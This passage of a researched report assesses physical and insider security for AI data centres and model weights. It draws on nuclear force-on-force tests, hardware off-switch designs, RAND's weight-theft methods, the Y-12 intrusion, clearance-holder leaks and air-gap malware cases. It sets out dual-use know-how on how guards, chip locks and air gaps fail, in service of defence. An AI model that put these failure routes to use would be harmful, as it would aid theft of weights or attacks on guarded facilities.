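EASI examines one path at a time and gives a single number. *Adversary path analysis of a physical protection design using a stochastic approach* extends it with software that uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, so it can also show how uncertain the answer is. The paper tests the software on a hypothetical nuclear site and includes attackers helped by an insider. The results still depend on someone's estimate of how likely a colleague is to notice the insider.

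Another approach is to have fewer people inside. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describes a design with minimal staff on site, no networking, fixed software and strict limits on what anyone may bring in. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites with similar restrictions for running finished models. Guards have less to watch when there are fewer visits and fewer objects. The restrictions also make the sites less useful, and RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

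Hackers can also make a physical attack easier, for example by disabling a sensor before a break-in. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) found that earlier methods missed such cases because they assessed physical and computer security separately. In the EASI formula, a disabled sensor lowers the chance of detection, perhaps to zero, while the guards still believe that the sensor works. Nuclear plants still struggle with cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings that the NRC issued at power plants in 2025, though the agency expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

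### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

A staged attack is the most realistic test of a site's security, short of a real one. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate security with "force-on-force" exercises at least once every three years. In 2025, NRC inspectors studied each site's defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of it. They then designed scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. At power plants, a mock attack team tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Both sides used simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards protected the plant.

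The NRC carried out 33 exercises that year, at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set before the guards stopped them. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding led to three cancellations. No year between 2018 and 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises.

Plants used to fail these tests much more often. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998 in an earlier programme failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, puts the failure rate since the programme's revival at about 5–10% of plants a year. Regular testing probably contributed to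 the improvement, but the NRC also tightened its security rules after the attacks of September 2001, so it is unclear from these figures how much the testing achieved.

The good record is weaker evidence about any single site. Whitehead and colleagues warn that a site usually holds too few exercises to give a reliable probability and that the results can be skewed. A site that would stop only half of such attacks still has a one-in-four chance of winning two exercises in a row. Nearly all the 2025 exercises also tested only protection against sabotage, so an AI developer can learn little from them about catching a thief with a drive in his pocket.

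The NRC is now changing the programme. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they said encouraged a "win or lose" mindset. Plant owners could also write more of the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The staff planned to cap the difficulty of scenarios and stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unattended openings.

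The commissioners approved the new treatment of results and the owners' larger role in April 2026. They went further in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), directing staff to switch to observing a single owner-run exercise once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. The agency says in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* that its wider changes to security inspections keep the same basic goals with about half the resources. Lyman calls the move to owner-run exercises legally dubious and notes that the staff had not offered it as an option. The law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest in the exercises, which will be harder once the owner both runs the test and has to pay for any weakness it reveals.

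An AI company that guards its own data centre and also approves it, as the SL5 draft allows, would have the same conflict of interest. Mock attacks would give more convincing evidence if the attackers chose their own scenarios and reported to someone outside the company. The IAEA wants nuclear sites to run exercises for both theft and sabotage. Exercises at AI data centres would also have to include a technician with a valid badge who tries to leave with a drive or install an unauthorised device.

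## How soon could a thief use stolen weights, stolen chips or a captured data centre?

Even if the guards arrive too late, the thieves may not be able to use what they have taken immediately. This delay lasts hours, weeks or months rather than minutes, depending on whether they have the weights, the chips or the whole site, and whether the hardware has its own locks.

### Stolen weights

Unencrypted weights are the quickest to use. A thief needs only suitable chips, knowledge of the model's architecture and software to run it. Free software for running large models is widely available, though the thief may have to adapt it to an unfamiliar architecture.

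Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten accelerators can hold them, and a few more provide the working memory needed to run the model. A state agency or technology company will already have that many, and a criminal could rent them. Running costs are also low. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a 100-million-token test of GLM-5.2, a leading model that anyone can download, cost about $46 in 2026.

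A prepared team could probably start using stolen, unencrypted weights within days. It would need far more chips to serve millions of customers than to use the model for help with cyberattacks or research.

If the weights are encrypted and the developer keeps the key safe, the delay could last for years or never end.

### Stolen chips

Someone who steals accelerators also needs servers, fast network links, power and cooling. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a rack of AI accelerators draws 30 to 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres can't run such racks unless they are rebuilt.

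A thief with spare space in a modern AI data centre might install complete racks within weeks, but one who had to build the power and cooling first could need a year or more. Some buyers of illicit chips seem able to house them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that large numbers of AI chips have reached countries under US export controls.

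O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically train frontier models on a very large number of chips, for example more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A lorry carrying ten racks of 72 accelerators would hold 720, less than 1% of that number. Those chips would still be plenty to run a trained model, so stolen chips are most useful to someone who already has the weights.

### A captured data centre

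Someone who captures a working AI data centre has everything a chip thief lacks, and may be able to use any model already loaded there at once. They may also be able to copy the weights and send them elsewhere in less than an hour, after which losing the building would matter much less to them.

Using the site for longer is harder. Help Net Security reports that the OpenAI-Oracle data centre in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, and a captor could hardly supply that much power himself. The grid operator could cut the site off from outside the fence, leaving only any backup power it has. If the servers then restart, they may need keys that the developer keeps elsewhere. The hardware also fails often, so the captor needs technicians who know the site and will cooperate.

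Soldiers raided data centres during Myanmar's coup of 1 February 2021. They arrived at midnight and cut internet cables, and at one site they smashed monitors to threaten the staff, according to *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), a Reuters investigation published by Inquirer News. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald adds that soldiers cut wires without knowing what they were severing, and ordered technicians to switch off the internet. Internet Society's *National shutdown* records that internet providers went down at different times and to different extents, which suggests that the army had no central switch.

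Most of the internet was back within hours. The army then controlled it through the companies that ran it, sending them lists of phone numbers to block and ordering them to shut down the internet every night. According to Inquirer News, executives who protested were told to keep quiet or risk losing their licences. In the months before the coup, officials had also ordered the companies to install interception software.

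Soldiers with wire cutters could disable a data centre in one night, but the army relied on the companies' own staff to run the networks the way it wanted. It could compel them because it had become the government. A foreign force or criminal gang could threaten the staff it found inside, but not the grid operator or the people holding keys in another city. The comparison is loose because these were telecoms sites and the army first wanted them switched off. A captor who wanted to run an AI model would probably have a harder task than the army did.

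### Enclosures and location checks

Chip designers could lengthen these delays by building locks into the hardware. One option is a tamper-responsive enclosure, a casing that detects interference and then erases secrets or disables the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) contrasts this with a tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows signs of having been opened. That is enough for an inspector checking whether a chip's owner has cheated, but it doesn't stop a thief who doesn't mind being found out.

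*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of casing in a larger proposal called flexHEG. FlexHEG is mainly meant to let countries check that others are keeping agreements about AI, but it would also hinder thieves. The casing would contain the accelerator, all its memory and a secure processor between the accelerator and the outside world. If someone tampered with the casing, the device would erase any secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

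The secure processor could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular flexHEG chips. This extends confidential computing, an existing feature that keeps data encrypted during use. It would help with stolen weights, the quickest of the three to use, because a thief could no longer run a copied file on his own hardware. However, the developer would have to make sure no unencrypted copy existed elsewhere.

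The chips would need regular updates to their firmware, the low-level software that controls them, perhaps every three months. Without an update, the secure processor would stop the accelerator. A set number of approved parties would have to sign each update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a basic version that only limits how many chips can work together, which would prevent those parties from imposing ever stricter rules. A thief might be able to do the same. The limit would make it hard to train a large model on stolen chips, but the thief could perhaps still run one.

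A location check can reveal that chips have gone missing. A trusted server sends each chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. But a thief can keep the chip offline, so the check delays a thief only if the chip stops working when the server can't confirm its location. Chips in a captured data centre still pass the check because they haven't moved.

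### An off-switch made of thousands of locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that would put thousands of off-switches in each accelerator. An off-switch is a circuit that stops a chip working unless it receives a valid, regularly renewed authorisation. Each of these "security blocks" would control a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or one that routes data.

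To renew its authorisation, a block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and that part of the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The chip contains no secret for a thief to extract, and an old authorisation won't work again because the random number is different each time.

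Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

A thief would have to defeat all or most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If he has to defeat 1,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99% of the time, his chance of unlocking the chip is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, assuming the blocks fail independently. A flaw shared by all of them would invalidate this calculation, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography.

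In that design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and every authorisation must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie assumes about 100 authorisations over five years. A thief who had recorded all 100 would know about half the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed for a new authorisation, which leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the chip allows one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

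The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A thief who unplugs a chip therefore needs a new authorisation to use it. Someone who captures a data centre can keep using the chips until the allowance runs out or the power goes off.

### What if an authorisation lasts 30 days?

Suppose each authorisation lasts 30 days, and an attacker captures the site at a random moment. The time left is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days, so the average is:

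(0 + 30) / 2 = 15 days

A captor who doesn't defeat the lock can use the chips for 15 days on average. This assumes that the authoriser learns of the capture and stops issuing authorisations, and that the captor keeps the power on. Petrie's blocks measure the allowance in operations rather than days, so the captor could make it last longer by running the chips more slowly.

Attackers who know the schedule can strike just after a renewal and get the full 30 days. They also get the full 30 days if the operator tops up the allowance every day. With flexHEG's example of an update every three months, a captor would have about 45 days on average. An authorisation that lasts 2 days would leave only 1 day on average, but it would also stop the rightful owner's work if the connection to the authoriser failed for 2 days. Petrie suggests a period of days for this reason, with satellite links or hand-carried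 storage devices as backups. An air-gapped site could use hand-carried devices all the time.

The captor can work on the lock while the chips are still running. If defeating it takes 60 days, he can use the chips for an average of 15 days before they stop, then must wait an average of 45 days to use them again. If it takes only 10 days, there is a two-in-three chance that the chips never stop.

### Guards and locks together

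Guards make the locks more useful because physical tampering takes time. An intruder who has 8 minutes before the guards arrive can't take apart a rack of accelerators and defeat thousands of circuits on each one. He has to carry the chips away, which cuts their power and cancels their authorisation. If the site had no guards, he could work on the chips in place or return on later nights.

The locks also help if attackers overcome the guards. If the attackers needed 60 days to defeat the off-switch, the army or police could retake the building several weeks later and still deny them long-term use of the chips. The 60 days is an invented figure, and a real estimate would have to come from tests by skilled attackers. RAND warned in 2024 that breaking into protected hardware is difficult but within reach of skilled state teams, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers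 as an open challenge. Before attacking, a state could also practise on chips it had bought legally.

An off-switch also creates a new target, the authoriser's key. Anyone who stole it could authorise as many chips as they liked, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, controlling physical access to each, and requiring several parties to sign. The authoriser would therefore need guarded facilities of its own.

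### What exists so far

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design. Chip makers should be able to manufacture it because it uses standard circuit components, but they would have to include it in a new generation of accelerators. FlexHEG was slightly further along in 2024, when Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way. The proof of concept used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

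Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chip makers would need 1–4 years to add it to all leading accelerator designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would finish between about 2030 and 2034.

Two other routes would be faster. Engineers could add parts to finished accelerators, for example by replacing the component that connects each one to the network, or change the firmware so that existing chips need occasional authorisation. Petrie and Aarne warn that thieves may find added parts easier to separate from the accelerator, and that firmware relies on the chip's existing, limited protection against physical attack. Firmware seems the most realistic option for data centres under construction,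 though it might not delay a state for long.

### How long does the delay have to last?

Stolen chips would probably stay useful for years. If older accelerators remain useful for about three years after a new generation appears, a thief who needs six months to unlock them still gets most of their value. A lock that holds for six months helps mainly by giving the owner time to recover the chips.

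Weights lose their value much faster, because other developers keep publishing better ones. Once an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, matches the stolen one, most thieves would have been better off waiting. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on a common index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

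Other estimates from 2026 are longer. The research institute Epoch AI found an average gap of 4 months since January. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reported a similar gap of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. AISI tested the same model on short cybersecurity tasks and put it 5 months behind, so the estimate depends a good deal on the tests.

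If the true gap is between three and eight months, a lock that delays the use of stolen weights by 15 days removes 6% to 16% of the thief's lead, and one that holds for half a year removes most or all of it. These figures apply to released models. A thief who takes an unreleased model gets a longer lead, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

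Dangerous capabilities are the exception, because a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws can still do so just as well after a better model appears. The thief may lose his lead over rivals, but his victims are no safer unless they have improved their defences. Open-weight models also seem to take longer to catch up in cyber than they do overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with the closed frontier in October 2026, while AISI's range in July was 4–7 months.

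The gap could be longer still for the most dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an earlier version of the open-weight model Raschka names as the leader, was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

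Even a few weeks' delay may be useful in such a case. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the most capable closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar ones. A lock on stolen weights would restore some of that time if defenders knew about the theft. A few weeks would help much less against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because governments can't develop and distribute vaccines as quickly as software companies can release updates.

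## Which attacks get past the guards?

Guards and hardware locks delay attackers who have to reach the machines, but many attackers don't need to. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 methods of stealing a model's weights, and only seven depend on unauthorised physical access. The report finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38.

### What guarding adds against each method

The table lists RAND's nine categories. The last column is a judgement about a site with guards, searches and hardened walls but ordinary computer security.

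| Category | Methods | Example | What guarding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Almost nothing |
| Stealing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Almost nothing |
| Breaking the access-control system | 4 | Using a hidden weakness in its encryption | Almost nothing |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection | Little, since the copy may be elsewhere |
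| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating a model through its public service | Almost nothing |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Planting a microphone, or crossing an air gap | A fair amount |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in | A great deal, with one exception |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Little |
| Recruited people | 5 | Bribing an employee | Some |

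The physical methods RAND counts include talking or breaking one's way in, leaving an infected device for an employee to pick up, fooling electronic locks and cameras, opening hardware built to resist tampering, staging an armed break-in, and seizing the site by military force. A site's guards can help against these six of RAND's 38 methods, but not against an attack on a company device somewhere else, such as an employee's home or hotel room.

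Attackers use some methods far more often than others, so a count of methods doesn't measure risk. RAND cites more than 20,000 reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12% of which had some physical element. Probably few of those organisations were guarded like a weapons plant, so the share at guarded sites may be quite different.

Guarding also changes who has to carry out the attack. RAND notes that if a building is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to itself. At a Japanese bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Armed guards and searches would force a state to send trained people instead, whom investigators can trace back to it more easily.

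Fifteen of the methods are conventional hacking, which an attacker can do from another continent. Fences do almost nothing to stop these attacks, and hackers can sometimes weaken the physical protection too. One group got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada. Such access could show an intruder where the blind spots are, though the group didn't use it for a burglary.

A guarded site is still vulnerable to compromised suppliers because it has to buy equipment and software from outside. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers tampered with a widely used program to reach Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon. Another group entered the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling systems and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. AI data centres depend heavily on cooling equipment, which outside firms usually make and service. Inspectors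 at the gate may find an extra component in a server, but they have little chance of finding a flaw hidden in a chip or in millions of lines of code.

Guarding helps against recruited staff only when they try to carry something out of the facility. It doesn't stop the recruitment. RAND explains that a recruiter needn't admit to working for a foreign state, or even ask for anything that sounds like spying. The recruiter might claim to want to slow AI down when talking to an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast, or to want more transparency when talking to one who thinks the company is too secretive.

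Guards can't stop customers from distilling a model through its public service. Customers can also try to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers with normal customer access have already recovered a small part of several OpenAI models this way. Some of RAND's experts thought it would be very easy to steal a whole model with this method, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

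### How the experts scored the methods

RAND asked its experts to rate from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker. They gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, since RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. RAND disregarded any view that known cases directly contradicted.

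Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds when carried out by the attacker in that class who is best at the method. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, except that it also had any particular defence the method targets.

The scores are hard to apply to a guarded site because a high score for walking into a building describes a company with ordinary locks and no armed guards. A low score can also mislead, because a state can try repeatedly. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

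The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, recruited staff, unusual routes into a network, and the abilities of the strongest states. They disagreed especially about signals leaking from equipment. The scores are therefore least certain for several of the attacks that guarded sites are meant to stop.

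The same split appeared two years later, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting research ideas. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded, soundproofed facilities were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against foreign states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that never became public, and they may also be used to working in such buildings. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these matters.

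### Three protesters at Y-12

In 2012 three peace activists walked up to a store of bomb-grade uranium at one of the most heavily guarded sites in the United States. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, arrived before dawn on 28 July with bolt cutters, hammers and spray paint.

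Huotari (2012), in *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms*, describes their route from a federal agent's sworn statement. The guards' side of the story comes from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Together they give this sequence:

1. The activists crossed a boundary fence with "No Trespassing" signs and climbed a partly wooded hill to another. They then walked about 600 metres, crossing a road that employees often use, to the first of three security fences around the uranium building.
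2. They cut through that fence and set off numerous alarms. While cutting the next one they severed alarm wires.
3. A guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera. It showed the intruders on the screen, but the guard didn't notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
4. The activists cut the last fence, painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and struck it with hammers. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
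5. A guard finally drove up and stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call. He noticed the activists when they walked over and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things from their bags until a supervisor arrived and secured the scene.

The guard told Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, that he was alone with the three intruders for three to five minutes and hadn't felt threatened. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility*, guards caught them after more than two hours.

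The sensors had worked, but the guards had reasons to doubt the alarms. *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, describes "sky-high" rates of false and nuisance alarms. If guards at the invented site in the earlier EASI example dismissed half of all genuine alarms, the probability of interrupting an intruder would fall from 0.73 to 0.37, with no change to the fences, sensors or response time.

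A fixed camera covering the activists' entry point had been broken for about six months. Y-12 had classified its cameras as "security significant" rather than critical, so repairs could wait. When staff tested equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal, so they missed a faulty feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

When security equipment was broken, Y-12 relied on sending a guard to look. That can work for a day or two, but the Inspector General found that Y-12 was doing it in place of repairs and that it may have made the guards complacent. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms, and another employed the guards, who often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. The guard contractor had also stopped its nightly interior patrols after the government told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security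 budget.

The site's ratings reflected none of this. The contractor responsible for the cameras had drafted its own performance evaluation for the previous year, which government officials then reviewed. Its "excellent" rating for security contributed to a $51 million incentive payment. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a government assessment found that Y-12 was highly likely to detect intruders. That finding was arguably correct, but the assessment covered only the alarm system, not how the guards would respond.

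Even after the break-in, tests of the guards weren't secure. In a follow-up report, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General said an inspector had found a copy of a knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. An earlier investigation, in 2004, had found that two guards saw computer simulations of the scenarios before a performance test. A company that runs its own mock attacks would have to keep its guards from seeing the plans in advance.

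The activists never tried to get into the building, so the intrusion doesn't show that a thief could have taken any uranium. They caused about $8,000 of damage, according to *USA v. Michael Walli* (2015), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. The court overturned their sabotage convictions because they had done nothing to weaken the country's defences. But the government shut the plant for 15 days after the intrusion to find out what had gone wrong. A developer that closed a data centre for that long would lose about 4% of the centre's computing for the year, even if the intruders had touched nothing.

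### Leaks by people with clearances

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all leaked secrets without having to break in. The US government had cleared them to handle secrets, and each had a job inside a secure workplace.

Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010 and gave them to the publisher WikiLeaks. The main problem was that she had too much access. Although she was a junior analyst, she could read files from all over the world that had little to do with her work and carry them out on a disc. Stricter limits on what she could open and copy would have made the leak much smaller, even with the same vetting.

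Snowden worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii and had been a systems administrator. In 2013 he took a large collection of secret files to Hong Kong and gave them to journalists. Administrators need broad access to keep computers running, and they can often get around controls that stop everyone else. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, responded by announcing a two-person rule for administrators. The engineers who maintain an AI cluster have similar power over its machines, so the SL5 draft's two-person rule matters more for them than for most employees.

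Teixeira's case is the most useful for judging a guarded building because *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), by the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, describes what happened inside one. He was a computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He received his Top Secret/SCI clearance in June 2021 and, by the FBI's estimate, began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him about 14 months later, in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

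His job was to maintain the classified network, which didn't require him to read the intelligence on it. But many of his colleagues believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could look at anything on the network. The unit encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

Colleagues noticed something wrong four times:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports. A supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
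- On 15 September, someone saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, and nobody checked whether he did.
- On 25 October, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know secrets he had no reason to know. His superiors ordered him to stop his research.
- On 30 January 2023, someone caught him reading intelligence again. Security officials received only a heavily toned-down account.

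The investigators concluded that three people had deliberately withheld what they knew, and that a full report could have ended the leak several months earlier. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". A two-person rule has the same weakness, because the second person may not report the first if they like them, doubt what they saw or don't want to ruin a career.

The building gave little protection at night. Sometimes the only people there were a three-person crew, whose main job was to watch the heating and ventilation and answer the phones. Although it was an open-storage facility, crew members could be alone in parts of it for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed. Many staff said people often followed one another through the doors without checking in separately.

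Vetting had found some negative information about Teixeira. The officials who assessed it decided it didn't rule him out, but they didn't pass it to his unit, which might otherwise have acted sooner. Frequent rechecks may not have helped much. The SL5 draft would rescreen staff in the most sensitive roles after 13 months, which for Teixeira would have been July 2022, about five months after the leaks began.

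Manning and Teixeira leaked text and photographs, which are far smaller than a model's weights and easier to take unnoticed. But a night crew like Teixeira's, maintaining the cooling at an AI data centre, would work within reach of the drives that hold the weights.

### Malware that crossed an air gap

An air gap stops most remote hacking, but people still have to carry items such as software updates and replacement parts across it, and these can contain malware. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz spread through US Defense Department networks, including classified ones. RAND traces it to a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The infection led the US military to create Cyber Command.

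Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to a 2019 Yahoo News investigation that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies to get a recruited mechanic into the plant, which had an air-gapped network, and he carried the malware in on a USB device. They had also attacked five suppliers in preparation. If that account is right, the guards admitted the mechanic because he had permission to be there.

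RAND also cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Many ran for years before anyone found them, and almost half could receive instructions and send responses back.

Isolated networks also connect to the outside by accident. Many US networks for Secret and Top Secret material automatically test whether data can get out. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This shows that air gaps fail regularly, but RAND doesn't say how many networks the figure covers or how long a typical connection lasted, so we can't use it to estimate how much anyone could steal.

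A brief internet connection is more dangerous for encryption keys than for model weights, because keys are much smaller. If an isolated network were accidentally online for one minute at a gigabit per second, malware already inside could send out about 7.5 gigabytes, less than 0.4% of a 2-terabyte model. It could send an encryption key in a tiny fraction of a second. Attackers might also try to cause a connection. RAND warns that they could disrupt an essential service in the hope that engineers rushing to repair it will plug an outside device into the isolated system, which SL5 forbids.

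### What the public record leaves out

These cases can't show how often guarded sites fail, and judging guards by famous failures alone would make them look less effective than they are. Successful break-ins become news, but sites seldom publicise the attempts they foil, and a spy agency that studies a site and gives up leaves nothing to report. For example, nobody knows how many people considered breaking into Y-12 before 2012 and decided against it.

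The record also leaves out many successful attacks. Y-12's intruders wanted attention, and the three leakers' secrets ended up in public, but a foreign state that copied a model's weights would want to keep the theft secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, and most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. Guards are also least likely to notice the quiet attacks that are missing from the record.

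No one can calculate the net effect of the two biases, so the public cases are better evidence of how sites fail than of how often they fail. In the cases described here, someone had permission to be inside, or someone saw a warning and did nothing.

The known leaks of AI weights fit that pattern. Meta sent the weights of its 2023 model to approved researchers, and a copy then appeared on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. Better guards at either company's data centre would not have prevented these leaks, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

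### Why research ideas are harder to guard than weights

Hardly anyone at a company needs to read all of a model's weights. But research ideas are useful only if researchers know them, so the ideas end up spread across code, documents and people's memories.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the most complicated. Attention, the central mechanism in the transformers behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also sometimes work out an idea from a finished product, so releasing a model may give away part of the idea.

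An extended version of RAND's list has 44 attack methods, up from 38. The additions include learning from former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Even amateurs could use several of the 44, including trickery and logging in with passwords that staff had left exposed, because these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or parties. They also saw a newer risk in companies' own AI assistants, which may have access to most of the code and could show a restricted method to an employee who isn't cleared to see it.

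A rival can gain a lot by stealing a developer's methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing (2^(12/8)) to match a competitor. A stolen method could close part of that gap and, unlike stolen weights, might remain useful for several generations of models. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it.

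Guarded buildings give ideas some protection. Soundproof rooms and a ban on phones make eavesdropping harder, and separating teams limits how much any one person knows. But researchers still know the ideas when they go home in the evening, and some eventually leave for a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters in their highest level of protection, which suggests how far a company would have to go to keep ideas from leaking.

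Recent court cases against AI company employees also concern knowledge and documents more than weights. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok chatbot before moving to OpenAI. Such disputes are common when employees change jobs.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips, and the software that links them into supercomputers, to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. Prosecutors said he did this by pasting the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saving it as PDFs. They said a colleague also scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. An entrance that checked more than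 a badge would have exposed the false badge scan, but it wouldn't have stopped the copying.

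## Is a guarded site safer from missiles and drones?

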